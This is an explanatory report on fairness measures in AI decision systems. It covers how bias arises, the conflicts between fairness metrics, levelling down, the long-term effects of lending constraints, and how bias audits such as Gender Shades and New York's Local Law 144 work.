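# Fairness and Bias-Mitigation Measures in AI Systems: Their Effects on Demographic Groups and the Consequences of Removing Them

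## What is a fairness intervention, and what counts as removing one?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, sort or advise people serve some groups worse than others, and what can be done about it. Such systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or extra medical care, whom a benefits office investigates for fraud, and which posts stay online. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term "algorithmic bias" for performance that is discriminatory, inaccurate or otherwise unequal by race, gender or another attribute. It traces the causes to every step from framing the problem to using the finished system.

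A fairness intervention is any measure meant to reduce unequal treatment or outcomes between groups in an AI system. It can be a line of code, a company policy or a statute. Because the term is so broad, people use "removal" for quite different events, which makes it hard to say what happens when somebody removes an intervention.

### How bias gets in

Nobody has to intend it. A model learns from records of past cases, and those records can mislead it in several ways.

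The data may be skewed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of face recognition tools trained on too few women and people with darker skin, which worked worst on dark-skinned women. Even a sample that mirrors the population may still include too few examples from a small minority for the model to learn from.

Developers may also pick a bad target (the quantity the model learns to predict). *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) describes the best-known case, a health-risk score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

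Data quality can also differ between groups. Suppose an employer judges applicants' reliability by references from former bosses, and those bosses call women unreliable for absences they would forgive in men. The references are then less accurate for women than for men, and a model trained on them will reproduce that error.

A proxy is an input that indirectly provides information about a protected trait. For example, a lender's model that isn't given race can still learn that ZIP code predicts repayment. Because housing in the United States is segregated, ZIP code also predicts race, so the model may reject many of the same Black borrowers it would have rejected if it had used race directly.

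Even accurate data can produce a gap in scores between groups. The average Black American has less income and wealth than the average white American, and a model that correctly reflects this will score Black loan applicants lower on average. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for a lender to act on such scores, and the question can't be settled with statistics.

### Measuring a gap

A small example illustrates most of the measures in use. A firm has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and a screening tool picks whom to interview. Suppose the firm later learns which applicants could have done the job: 50 from group A and 20 from group B. The share of a group that could have done the job is its base rate, which is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

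| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 20 |
| Invited to interview | 50 | 20 |
| Invited and able | 40 | 16 |
| Invited but not able | 10 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |

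The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the decision in question. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is half that threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool invites, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it invites. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of invited people who are suitable. The correct denominator for the false positive rate is everyone who should not have been flagged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition divides by everyone flagged, which gives one minus precision.

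The tool treats the groups identically when measured by true positive rate and precision, but it favours group A when measured by selection rate or false positive rate, assuming an interview is a benefit. An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable applicant from group B. If the tool selected people for fraud investigations instead, the same rates would disadvantage group A.

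A ratio alone can also hide large differences between datasets. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes two datasets with the same impact ratio. In one, women get almost as many loans as the overall approval rate would predict, and in the other they get only a quarter of the predicted number. This can happen because the ratio ignores how large each group is. When women make up nearly all the applicants, their approval rate is close to the overall rate.

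Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the usual fairness standard for scores is calibration. A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. For example, of the people who score 70%, 70 in 100 have the trait in both group A and group B. Calibration is closely related to equal precision, but a calibrated score can still yield unequal precision once somebody sets a cutoff, because one group's members may cluster just above the cutoff while the other group's members are far above it.

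### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the firm adjusts its tool to equalize error rates, so that it invites 80% of the able and 20% of the unsuitable in group B, as it does in group A. It then invites 16 able and 16 unsuitable people from group B. The impact ratio rises to 0.64, still short of four-fifths, while precision in group B falls from 80% to 50% because all twelve extra invitations go to people who cannot do the job. If the firm aims for the four-fifths rule instead, it must invite 40 people from group B, of whom at most 20 are able, so precision again cannot exceed 50%.

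The trouble is arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Correct flags then make up TPR × p of the group and wrong flags FPR × (1 − p). Precision fixes the proportion between the two: wrong flags stand to correct ones as 1 − PPV stands to PPV. Rearranged, this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. If the base rate is 50%, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate must be 20%. A base rate of 20% reduces the first factor to one quarter and the false positive rate to 5%. Any other model with the same PPV and TPR would have the same false positive rates at these base rates.

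Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants in the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, and with equal precision and equal true positive rates, the formula gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a larger share of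 white reoffenders.

Chouldechova then calculated how the gap in false positive rates would affect sentence lengths. If everyone labelled high-risk gets the longer of two sentences, the average sentences for people in the two groups who would not have reoffended differ by that gap times the difference between the two sentences. With false positive rates of 20% and 5% and sentences a year apart, the average difference is 1.8 months.

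In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. When base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can meet all three. If p is a group's base rate, x is the average score of people with the trait, and y is the average score of people without it, then the group's average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this to equal p. Because x and y are the same in both groups, that can hold for two different values of p only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is never wrong.

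So all three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. For a yes-or-no test, Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception. A test that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of true cases in each. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to judges and loan officers as much as to software.

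*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result. It sorts the common fairness measures into three families: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that correspond to the same risk in each group. When base rates differ, no imperfect but useful score can fully satisfy any two of them. The paper also proves that passing a finite set of fairness tests never shows that a model is fair, because wherever the groups' data differ, some further test will show a gap. This second theorem counts any statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, which is far broader than the usual meaning of the word. A more practical finding is that partial fairness is possible, but it involves a trade-off that gets worse as the difference in base rates grows.

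Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the classifier's decision will affect them. A designer can then equalise the groups' base rates, along with both error rates and precision. But if compliance is systematically harder for one group, this works only when the classifier's decision has different stakes for the two groups, which many people would call unfair in itself.

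A more basic worry is that the base rate may not have been measured properly. Records of reoffending are usually records of arrest, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In the hiring example, if managers underrate staff from group B, the true number of able applicants might be well above 20. Group B's selection rate would still be right, but its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision could all be wrong.

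The choice of fairness criterion depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sensible rule of thumb. For a screening test that leads to a second look, the priority is to miss equally few cases in each group. For detention, the false positive rate matters most, because a false positive means holding someone who would have done no harm. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single cutoff, calibration matters most.

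### Where interventions act

Engineers, managers and lawmakers intervene at different points, and the point largely determines who can undo the measure and who would notice.

| Where it acts | What somebody changes | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Adds, removes or reweights records | The next version trains on the raw data |
| Training | Makes the model pay for group gaps as well as errors | A developer drops the penalty |
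| Decision thresholds | Sets the cutoff separately for each group | One cutoff returns for everyone |
| A chatbot's instructions | Adds standing text on how to treat groups | An operator deletes the text |
| Platform rules | Bans or permits certain posts | The company rewrites the rule |
| Audits | Measures gaps, and perhaps publishes them | Nobody commissions the next one |
| Legal duties | Makes unjustified gaps costly | A court, agency or legislature withdraws the duty |

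Debiasing means changing a system's data, training, outputs or instructions to try to reduce a measured bias. Changing the data can require many new records. According to AIhub, making the COMPAS data exactly even would take more than 182,000, while about 11,600 would make it nearly even. During training, a developer may impose a fairness constraint, which is a mathematical condition such as equal selection rates or equal error rates. Adjusting thresholds is often the simplest method because it doesn't change the model.

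A bias audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The system's owner, a hired auditor, or an outsider without the owner's permission can run one. An audit doesn't correct anything by itself, so any benefit depends on what people do with the results.

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs is also a fairness intervention, though people often treat it as the neutral starting point. It changes the outcomes people receive, and it can help or hurt the group it is supposed to protect. It also doesn't guarantee even treatment. COMPAS does not use race, yet its false positive rates still differed by race. Deleting these inputs can also conflict with other interventions. A lender that sets separate cutoffs by racial group needs to know each applicant's race, so an order to ignore race would end that correction.

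### Three kinds of removal

The most direct kind of removal is switching off a technical correction. A bank might return to a single cutoff for all applicants, or an operator might delete a sentence from a chatbot's instructions, and the change may affect the very next decision. If the old version still exists, anyone with access to both versions can run them on the same cases and count the differences, but outsiders rarely have that access.

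An organisation can also remove a fairness intervention by ending a rule or disbanding a team. When a company dismisses the people who audit its models for bias, the models don't immediately change. Any harm comes later, when the company updates a model without checking it for bias, and is then hard to trace to the dismissals. Changes to platform rules can have an immediate effect, because moderators and filters may apply the new rules at once.

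Removal can also mean withdrawing the legal duty behind both, as is happening in the United States. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified unequal effects, without proof of intent. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate impact provisions of the main federal job discrimination law are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces it. In December the agency approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, which are the source of the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

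Yet rescinding a guideline does not repeal the statute behind it. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had told employers in July that their liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines, and advised them to keep monitoring. An employer that takes this advice changes nothing, so its applicants will see no effect, while another may stop testing its tools the same week. The effect of withdrawing a duty therefore depends on how thousands of organisations respond, which researchers have to observe separately.

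Some withdrawals also remove the data used to detect disparities. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in December to stop collecting large companies' yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. The agency's chair argues that it can still subpoena such data in an investigation, but its former general counsel replies that investigators used the figures to decide where to look.

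### Compared with what?

Any claim that a measure helped, or that removing it did harm, depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The right comparison is usually between outcomes for the same people under the same system, with and without the measure. Suppose the firm in the example corrects its tool and next year invites 30 people from group B instead of 20. The correction may have caused the increase, but the firm may also have advertised in new places and attracted a stronger pool of applicants. Running the old and new versions of the tool on the same applicants would distinguish the two explanations.

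Sometimes the relevant alternative is the human process that the system replaced. Suppose the firm's recruiters used to invite 12 people in 100 from group B. Then even the uncorrected tool, with its low impact ratio of 0.4, invited more of them than the recruiters did. If the recruiters had invited 28, the tool would have invited fewer. The table above would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the recruiters' rate. People are not necessarily fairer than a system, and they may not follow its advice evenly across groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding by Albright that judges imposed cash bail against a bail tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants.

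The choice of measure also matters. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, since they treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation. Kasy proposes judging automated decisions by their effects on people's welfare, both between and within groups. This standard is harder to apply, but it reveals problems that measuring the gap between groups would miss, such as levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

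Studies that follow real people to see who got the job, the loan or the treatment are the rarest kind. In many studies, researchers rerun old cases through a new model without affecting anyone. Others are experiments on models, such as sending a chatbot two CVs that differ only in the name.

Results from one kind of evaluation do not always carry over to another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The result looked like parity on the usual measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when it was measured against data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from invented candidates.

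## Does narrowing a gap make the worse-off group better off?

Most fairness measures compare one group with another and don't show how well either group is doing, so a gap can close while the worse-off group gains, loses or stays the same.

Suppose a cancer-screening system is used on two groups, each with 100 patients with cancer. It finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 70 in group B, so its true positive rates are 90% and 70%. A developer could equalise these rates at three levels.

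| True positive rates (A/B) | Cancers found | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 90/70, before any change | 160 | |
| 70/70 | 140 | Nobody, and 20 patients in group A lose a diagnosis |
| 80/80 | 160 | 10 patients in group B, while 10 in group A lose a diagnosis |
| 90/90 | 180 | 20 patients in group B |

The gap is zero in all three cases, but the 70/70 result is levelling down. If the developer reaches the 90/90 result by lowering the cutoff for group B, more healthy people in that group will have scans they don't need. Better training data might avoid this, but collecting it takes work.

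Published results often don't show which of these happened. Laugel's *When Mitigating Bias is Unfair* (2023) gives the example of a model that recommends employees for promotion. One correction promotes more women, another promotes fewer men, and a third does both. All three change two decisions, reduce the gap to zero and leave the model 80% accurate, so a manager comparing accuracy and fairness scores could not tell them apart.

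A model can also score better on a gap measure while being worse for both groups. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a model whose true positive rates for two groups are 50% and 60% with one whose rates are 65% and 95%. Both groups do better under the second model, but the first scores as fairer on a common measure based on the ratio between the best and worst groups' rates.

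### Why corrections often take from the better-off group

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces the problem to how developers choose between models. A rule requiring equal true positive rates doesn't specify what that rate should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule.

Suppose the screening system estimates that a patient in group B has a 45% chance of cancer and labels her low-risk. That label has a 55% chance of being right, and changing it to high-risk would lower the chance to 45%, a loss of 10 points. For a patient with a 20% chance of cancer, the same change would lose 60 points. The way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to relabel borderline cases in both groups, moving some in B to high-risk and some in A to low-risk. Reaching 90/90 would mean relabelling many more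 patients in B who are probably healthy by the system's estimates. Choosing labels this way is bad for cancer screening, because accuracy counts a missed tumour and an unnecessary scan as equal mistakes.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census income data. Under each of the three fairness constraints they tried, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. They call this levelling down if the advantaged group's loss did not produce the other group's gain. This report uses the term more narrowly.

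### Images and text

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found an even worse pattern in early tests on images. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, they trained models to recognise 13 attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces and compared accuracy for men and women. They then applied existing fairness methods, such as penalising gaps during training or adding generated images to balance the data. Each of these methods reduced accuracy for both groups, and gaps narrowed because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

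Their explanation divides a group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), bias from a model too simple to fit the data (B), and variance, the extra error that appears when the model meets new cases (V). The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

A large image model fits its training photographs almost perfectly, and each photograph has a single label, so N and B are close to zero and only the difference in variance remains. The training photographs show almost no gap, so a constraint that developers apply there has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new photographs can still shrink if the method makes the model less accurate, because a model that guesses at random has the same error rates for every group.

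This suggests helping the model generalise instead. Zietlow and colleagues generated extra, more varied faces for whichever group the model served worst. With 10,000 training images, accuracy rose slightly for the worse-served group, from 85.7% to 85.9%, and also rose overall. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer looking only at that gap would have rejected the improvement.

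Maheshwari and colleagues extended the tests to text and to groups that combine several traits, such as young women of one race. They compared four fairness methods with an uncorrected model on celebrity faces, tweets and two sets of written answers. When they divided the faces by one trait, all four methods helped the worst-off group, the best by 26 points. With four traits, only one method helped, by 3 points. Each extra trait splits the data into smaller groups, with fewer examples to learn from.

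A fairness score can improve even when the worst-off group does not benefit. In one result on the face data, a method called FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% in the best-off group and from 36% to 39% in the worst-off group, but the ratio-based fairness score improved. The 3-point rise is within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that FairGrad failed to help the worst-off group than that it harmed them. Another method, which trains the model to hide people's group membership, lowered the false positive rate in both groups on the same data.

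### Records in tables

Most decisions about jobs, loans and benefits use tables of facts about people rather than photographs. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on this kind of data. They used four types of model and five datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, for 44 tasks in all. In 32 of these tasks, the groups differed by one trait, which gave 256 comparisons across the eight methods, each averaged over 20 runs.

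| Measure | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, worse-off group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| Selection rate, better-off group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True positive rate, worse-off group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| True positive rate, better-off group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| False positive rate, worse-off group | 156 | 93 | 7 |

This is much closer to 80/80 than to 70/70. For example, reweighting, which makes records from underrepresented groups count more in training, raised the worse-off group's average selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the other group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. In the 12 tasks that combined two traits, the least favoured group's selection rate also rose in 57 of 84 comparisons and fell in four.

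Chen and colleagues think their results differ from those for images because of how well the models fit their training data. Their models still made errors on 9% of training cases after correction, so the methods had gaps to narrow, and the changes carried over to new cases. Part of the difference may also come from what the researchers measured, since a developer can always raise a group's selection rate by moving a cutoff but can't make a model better at recognising faces that way.

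They then applied the strongest method, MirrorFair, only to the worse-off group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The worse-off group did as well as before in 31 of the 32 tasks, and the better-off group had a higher selection rate than under full MirrorFair in 19. Accuracy was about the same. But the gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks, so this version looks less fair on the usual measure. It also selects about one more person in every 100, which an employer with a fixed number of interviews may not be able to do. And the system has to treat people differently by group, which the law may not allow.

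Even a real gain on one dataset may not hold on a slightly different one. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated slightly altered versions of datasets by changing assumptions about which factors influence which, such as whether gender affects occupation or the reverse. Two well-known methods that adjust a model's decisions after training gave inconsistent fairness results in most of these tests.

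### What happens after the decision

The higher false positive rate in the last row of the table above means that more people received the favourable decision without meeting the standard. If the decision is to offer an interview, this may take up an afternoon for an applicant who is then rejected, but an unaffordable loan can do the borrower lasting damage.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this with credit scores. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, gains c₊ points for repaying and loses c₋ points for defaulting, the expected change in the score is

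change = ρ × c₊ − (1 − ρ) × c₋

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 15 points on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15). The break-even chance is two in three, and below that a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

Now suppose group B consists of five equal parts with different chances of repaying, and the bank lends to the safest first.

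| Share of group B with loans | Chance of repayment in the fifth just added | Average change for each new borrower | Average change across group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 80% | +30 | +16.5 |
| 60% | 70% | +7.5 | +18 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +10.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −6 |

If a default costs the bank three times what it earns from a repaid loan, it will lend only to people with at least a 75% chance of repaying, who make up 40% of group B. A fairness constraint that raises that share to between 40% and 64% helps the group. At 64%, the group's average score gain falls back to 16.5 points, the same as with no constraint. Beyond that, group B does worse than it would without the constraint, and above about 93% its average score falls. A constraint has no effect if the bank's own choices already satisfy it.

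The selection rate the bank settles on depends partly on the size of the groups. If the bank would lend to 90% of group A without the rule, and group B is a small minority, requiring equal selection rates will push B's rate close to 90%, because changing its lending to the larger group would cost the bank more. Group B's average gain then drops to about 2 points.

Requiring equal true positive rates instead can cause the same kind of harm. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank was already lending to a larger share of that group's borrowers who would repay than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found no general rule for which constraint is better. Either constraint is more likely to help when the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, because the bank then lends that group too little.

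These results come from a model and from simulations using about 300,000 credit scores from 2003, and no real lending decisions were changed. The model assumes that being refused a loan does not change a person's score on average, and it covers only one round of decisions. The effects could be more favourable over a longer period. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hu and Chen in which equal selection rates in a temporary labour market eventually lead to equitable results in the permanent one.

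If a lender can predict these later effects, it can aim for them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the example, that rate would be 60% if the bank accepts the lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a training method that keeps the chance of returning a model with harmful long-term effects below a limit set by the user. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods estimate delayed effects from what happened after earlier decisions, so an organisation using them needs to keep track of the people it accepted.

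### Six corrections at a college

A correction may affect different people from those its fairness measure counts. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested this using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact those it flags as at risk. The college can't see inside the software or retrain it, so it can only adjust the results.

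The researchers built their own copy of such a system and tried six after-the-fact corrections on 42,138 student records kept out of training. Before correction, the system flagged about 18% of students. It missed 44% of the domestic students and 56% of the international students who went on to fail, withdraw or transfer. The table shows the results of correcting for residency, except for MBS, which had its main effect when the researchers corrected for gender.

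| Correction | Effect on struggling students | Effect on advisers' lists |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair: one retuned cutoff for everyone | Missed 50% of domestic students, up from 44% | Somewhat shorter |
| Decoupled classifiers: a separate adjustment for each group | No change | No change |
| Reject option: relabels borderline students by group | Missed 38% of domestic students, down from 44%, but slightly more international students | Longer, with more domestic students |
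| MBS: flips predictions to equalise true positive rates | Missed 84% of women, up from 56%, and 73% of men, up from 41% | About two-thirds shorter |
| Bias mitigation: replaces predictions that seem to depend on group | Missed 77% of international students, up from 56% | About half as many international students |
| GBCP: sets cutoffs to flag half of each group | Missed 16% of domestic and 9% of international students | About three times as long |

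MBS is the clearest case of what the researchers call fairness theatre. It predicted success for nearly everyone, so most of the students who needed help no longer appeared on the advisers' lists. The result looks like levelling up because these predictions also raised the true positive rate (the share of successful students correctly predicted to succeed) to over 99% for both women and men.

GBCP, by contrast, found most of the struggling students, but at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm. GBCP might be an improvement, though, at a college with the budget for enough advisers.

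Two of the corrections, reject option and bias mitigation, also favoured the wrong group by the researchers' own standard, because the researchers' versions assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. When the researchers told reject option to favour domestic students instead, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 8.6, but the system wrongly predicted success for 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%, so it missed more students who needed help.

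The exact figures may not apply to the college's real software, because the researchers could not compare their copy's predictions with the software's. They also had to adapt some of the methods. Because the study used old records, it can't show whether students on a longer or shorter list would have done better.

### Is equality worth having for its own sake?

The philosophical dispute is about cases like 70/70, where equality makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that by measuring only gaps, the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default", in which equality is the only thing that counts. Moral philosophers have long objected to that view. It implies that a city could improve matters by abolishing public housing, so that nobody has any. It also implies that if a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, it is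 better for all three to drown.

Mittelstadt and colleagues add reasons specific to algorithms. In medicine, better performance is valuable in itself, so 70/70 means 20 more missed cancers for no benefit. Deliberately giving one group worse care also fails to show equal concern for its members and can undermine solidarity between groups. Finally, an organisation that does this can report success without fixing the poor data or unequal access to care that caused the gap.

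Defenders of equality can reply that being treated worse than other people is a wrong in itself, even if correcting it makes no one's diagnosis more accurate. On this view, 70/70 is better than 90/70 in one respect, though it may still be worse overall. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can consistently choose to save two of the lifeboat's passengers. Equality may also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure, such as less stigma. Egalitarians can also make the political argument that people with influence have more reason to get a system fixed if it fails everyone equally.

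These replies show that equality can have value without a gain in accuracy, but not that it is worth 20 missed cancers. Deciding that would require weighing the benefits against the loss, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers don't currently do the measurement or analysis needed.

The objection to levelling down is much weaker when places are limited. If an employer has 70 interviews to offer, group B can get more of them only if group A gets fewer. The applicants in group A who lose interviews may still feel wronged, but those interviews go to applicants in group B.

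Where places aren't limited, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. In the screening example, a minimum true positive rate of 85% would raise group B's rate from 70% to 85% and leave group A's at 90%. Doctors would find 15 more cancers in group B and miss no more in group A, but a rate of 70% for both groups would still score better on a measure of the gap alone.

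## Do bias audits change the systems they examine?

For a bias audit to help the group a system treats worse, someone must measure how the system treats different groups and publish the result. Customers, journalists, regulators or courts must then put pressure on whoever can change the system, and that organisation must correct it in a way that helps the worse-off group. If any step fails, the group may get nothing from the audit. A company that audits its own system can skip publication and outside pressure, but outsiders then rarely learn what it found or fixed.

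Auditing seems to have led to changes in the best-known early case, which concerned software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. This has mostly not happened in New York City, where a law tried to make audits of hiring tools routine.

### Naming the companies

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from three companies on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They split the results by both sex and skin tone, because a good overall score can hide failures on one group. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published these figures.

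Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two additional companies and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The gap closed because the products got better at classifying darker-skinned women, not because they got worse at classifying lighter-skinned men, whose error rates stayed below 1%.

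Bad publicity may have pushed the three named companies to fix their products, while the other two felt no such pressure. The timing fits this explanation, but the first audit didn't test Kairos or Amazon, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and a product can improve on formal portraits without improving as much on other images.

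Lowering the error rate also doesn't necessarily benefit the people being classified. Software that sorts everyone into men and women can't be right about non-binary people, and a woman may not want a shop's camera to guess her sex, however accurately. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender classifier, along with other features that inferred personal traits from faces.

Matching two photographs of the same person is a different task, and it matters more for policing and border control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 matching algorithms in 2019. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters. The tested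 algorithms are now seven years old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's products.

### What New York requires

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants who live in the city that the software is in use. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

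The main measure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example for a tool that screens CVs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
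| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Both ratios meet the four-fifths threshold. The auditor must also report ratios for combinations of sex and race, and the lowest of these is 0.79, for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because ratios based on so few people are unreliable, an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

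Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 might come from one group and four from the other, a ratio of 0.25.

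Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action based on the audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In the second worked example in the department's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the law.

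### What a published ratio leaves out

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. In the CV example, the auditor left out 250 people whom the tool had assessed but whose race or sex the employer didn't know. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one of them, including them would lower the selection rate for Black applicants to 170 of 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

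Neither extreme is likely. But if 38 of the 250 were Black, the same proportion as among the applicants whose race is known, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths line.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, made this kind of calculation for real audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The race or sex of some applicants was missing from 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. Employers can't fill in the missing data by estimating race from names or addresses, because the city doesn't allow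 auditors to use inferred data.

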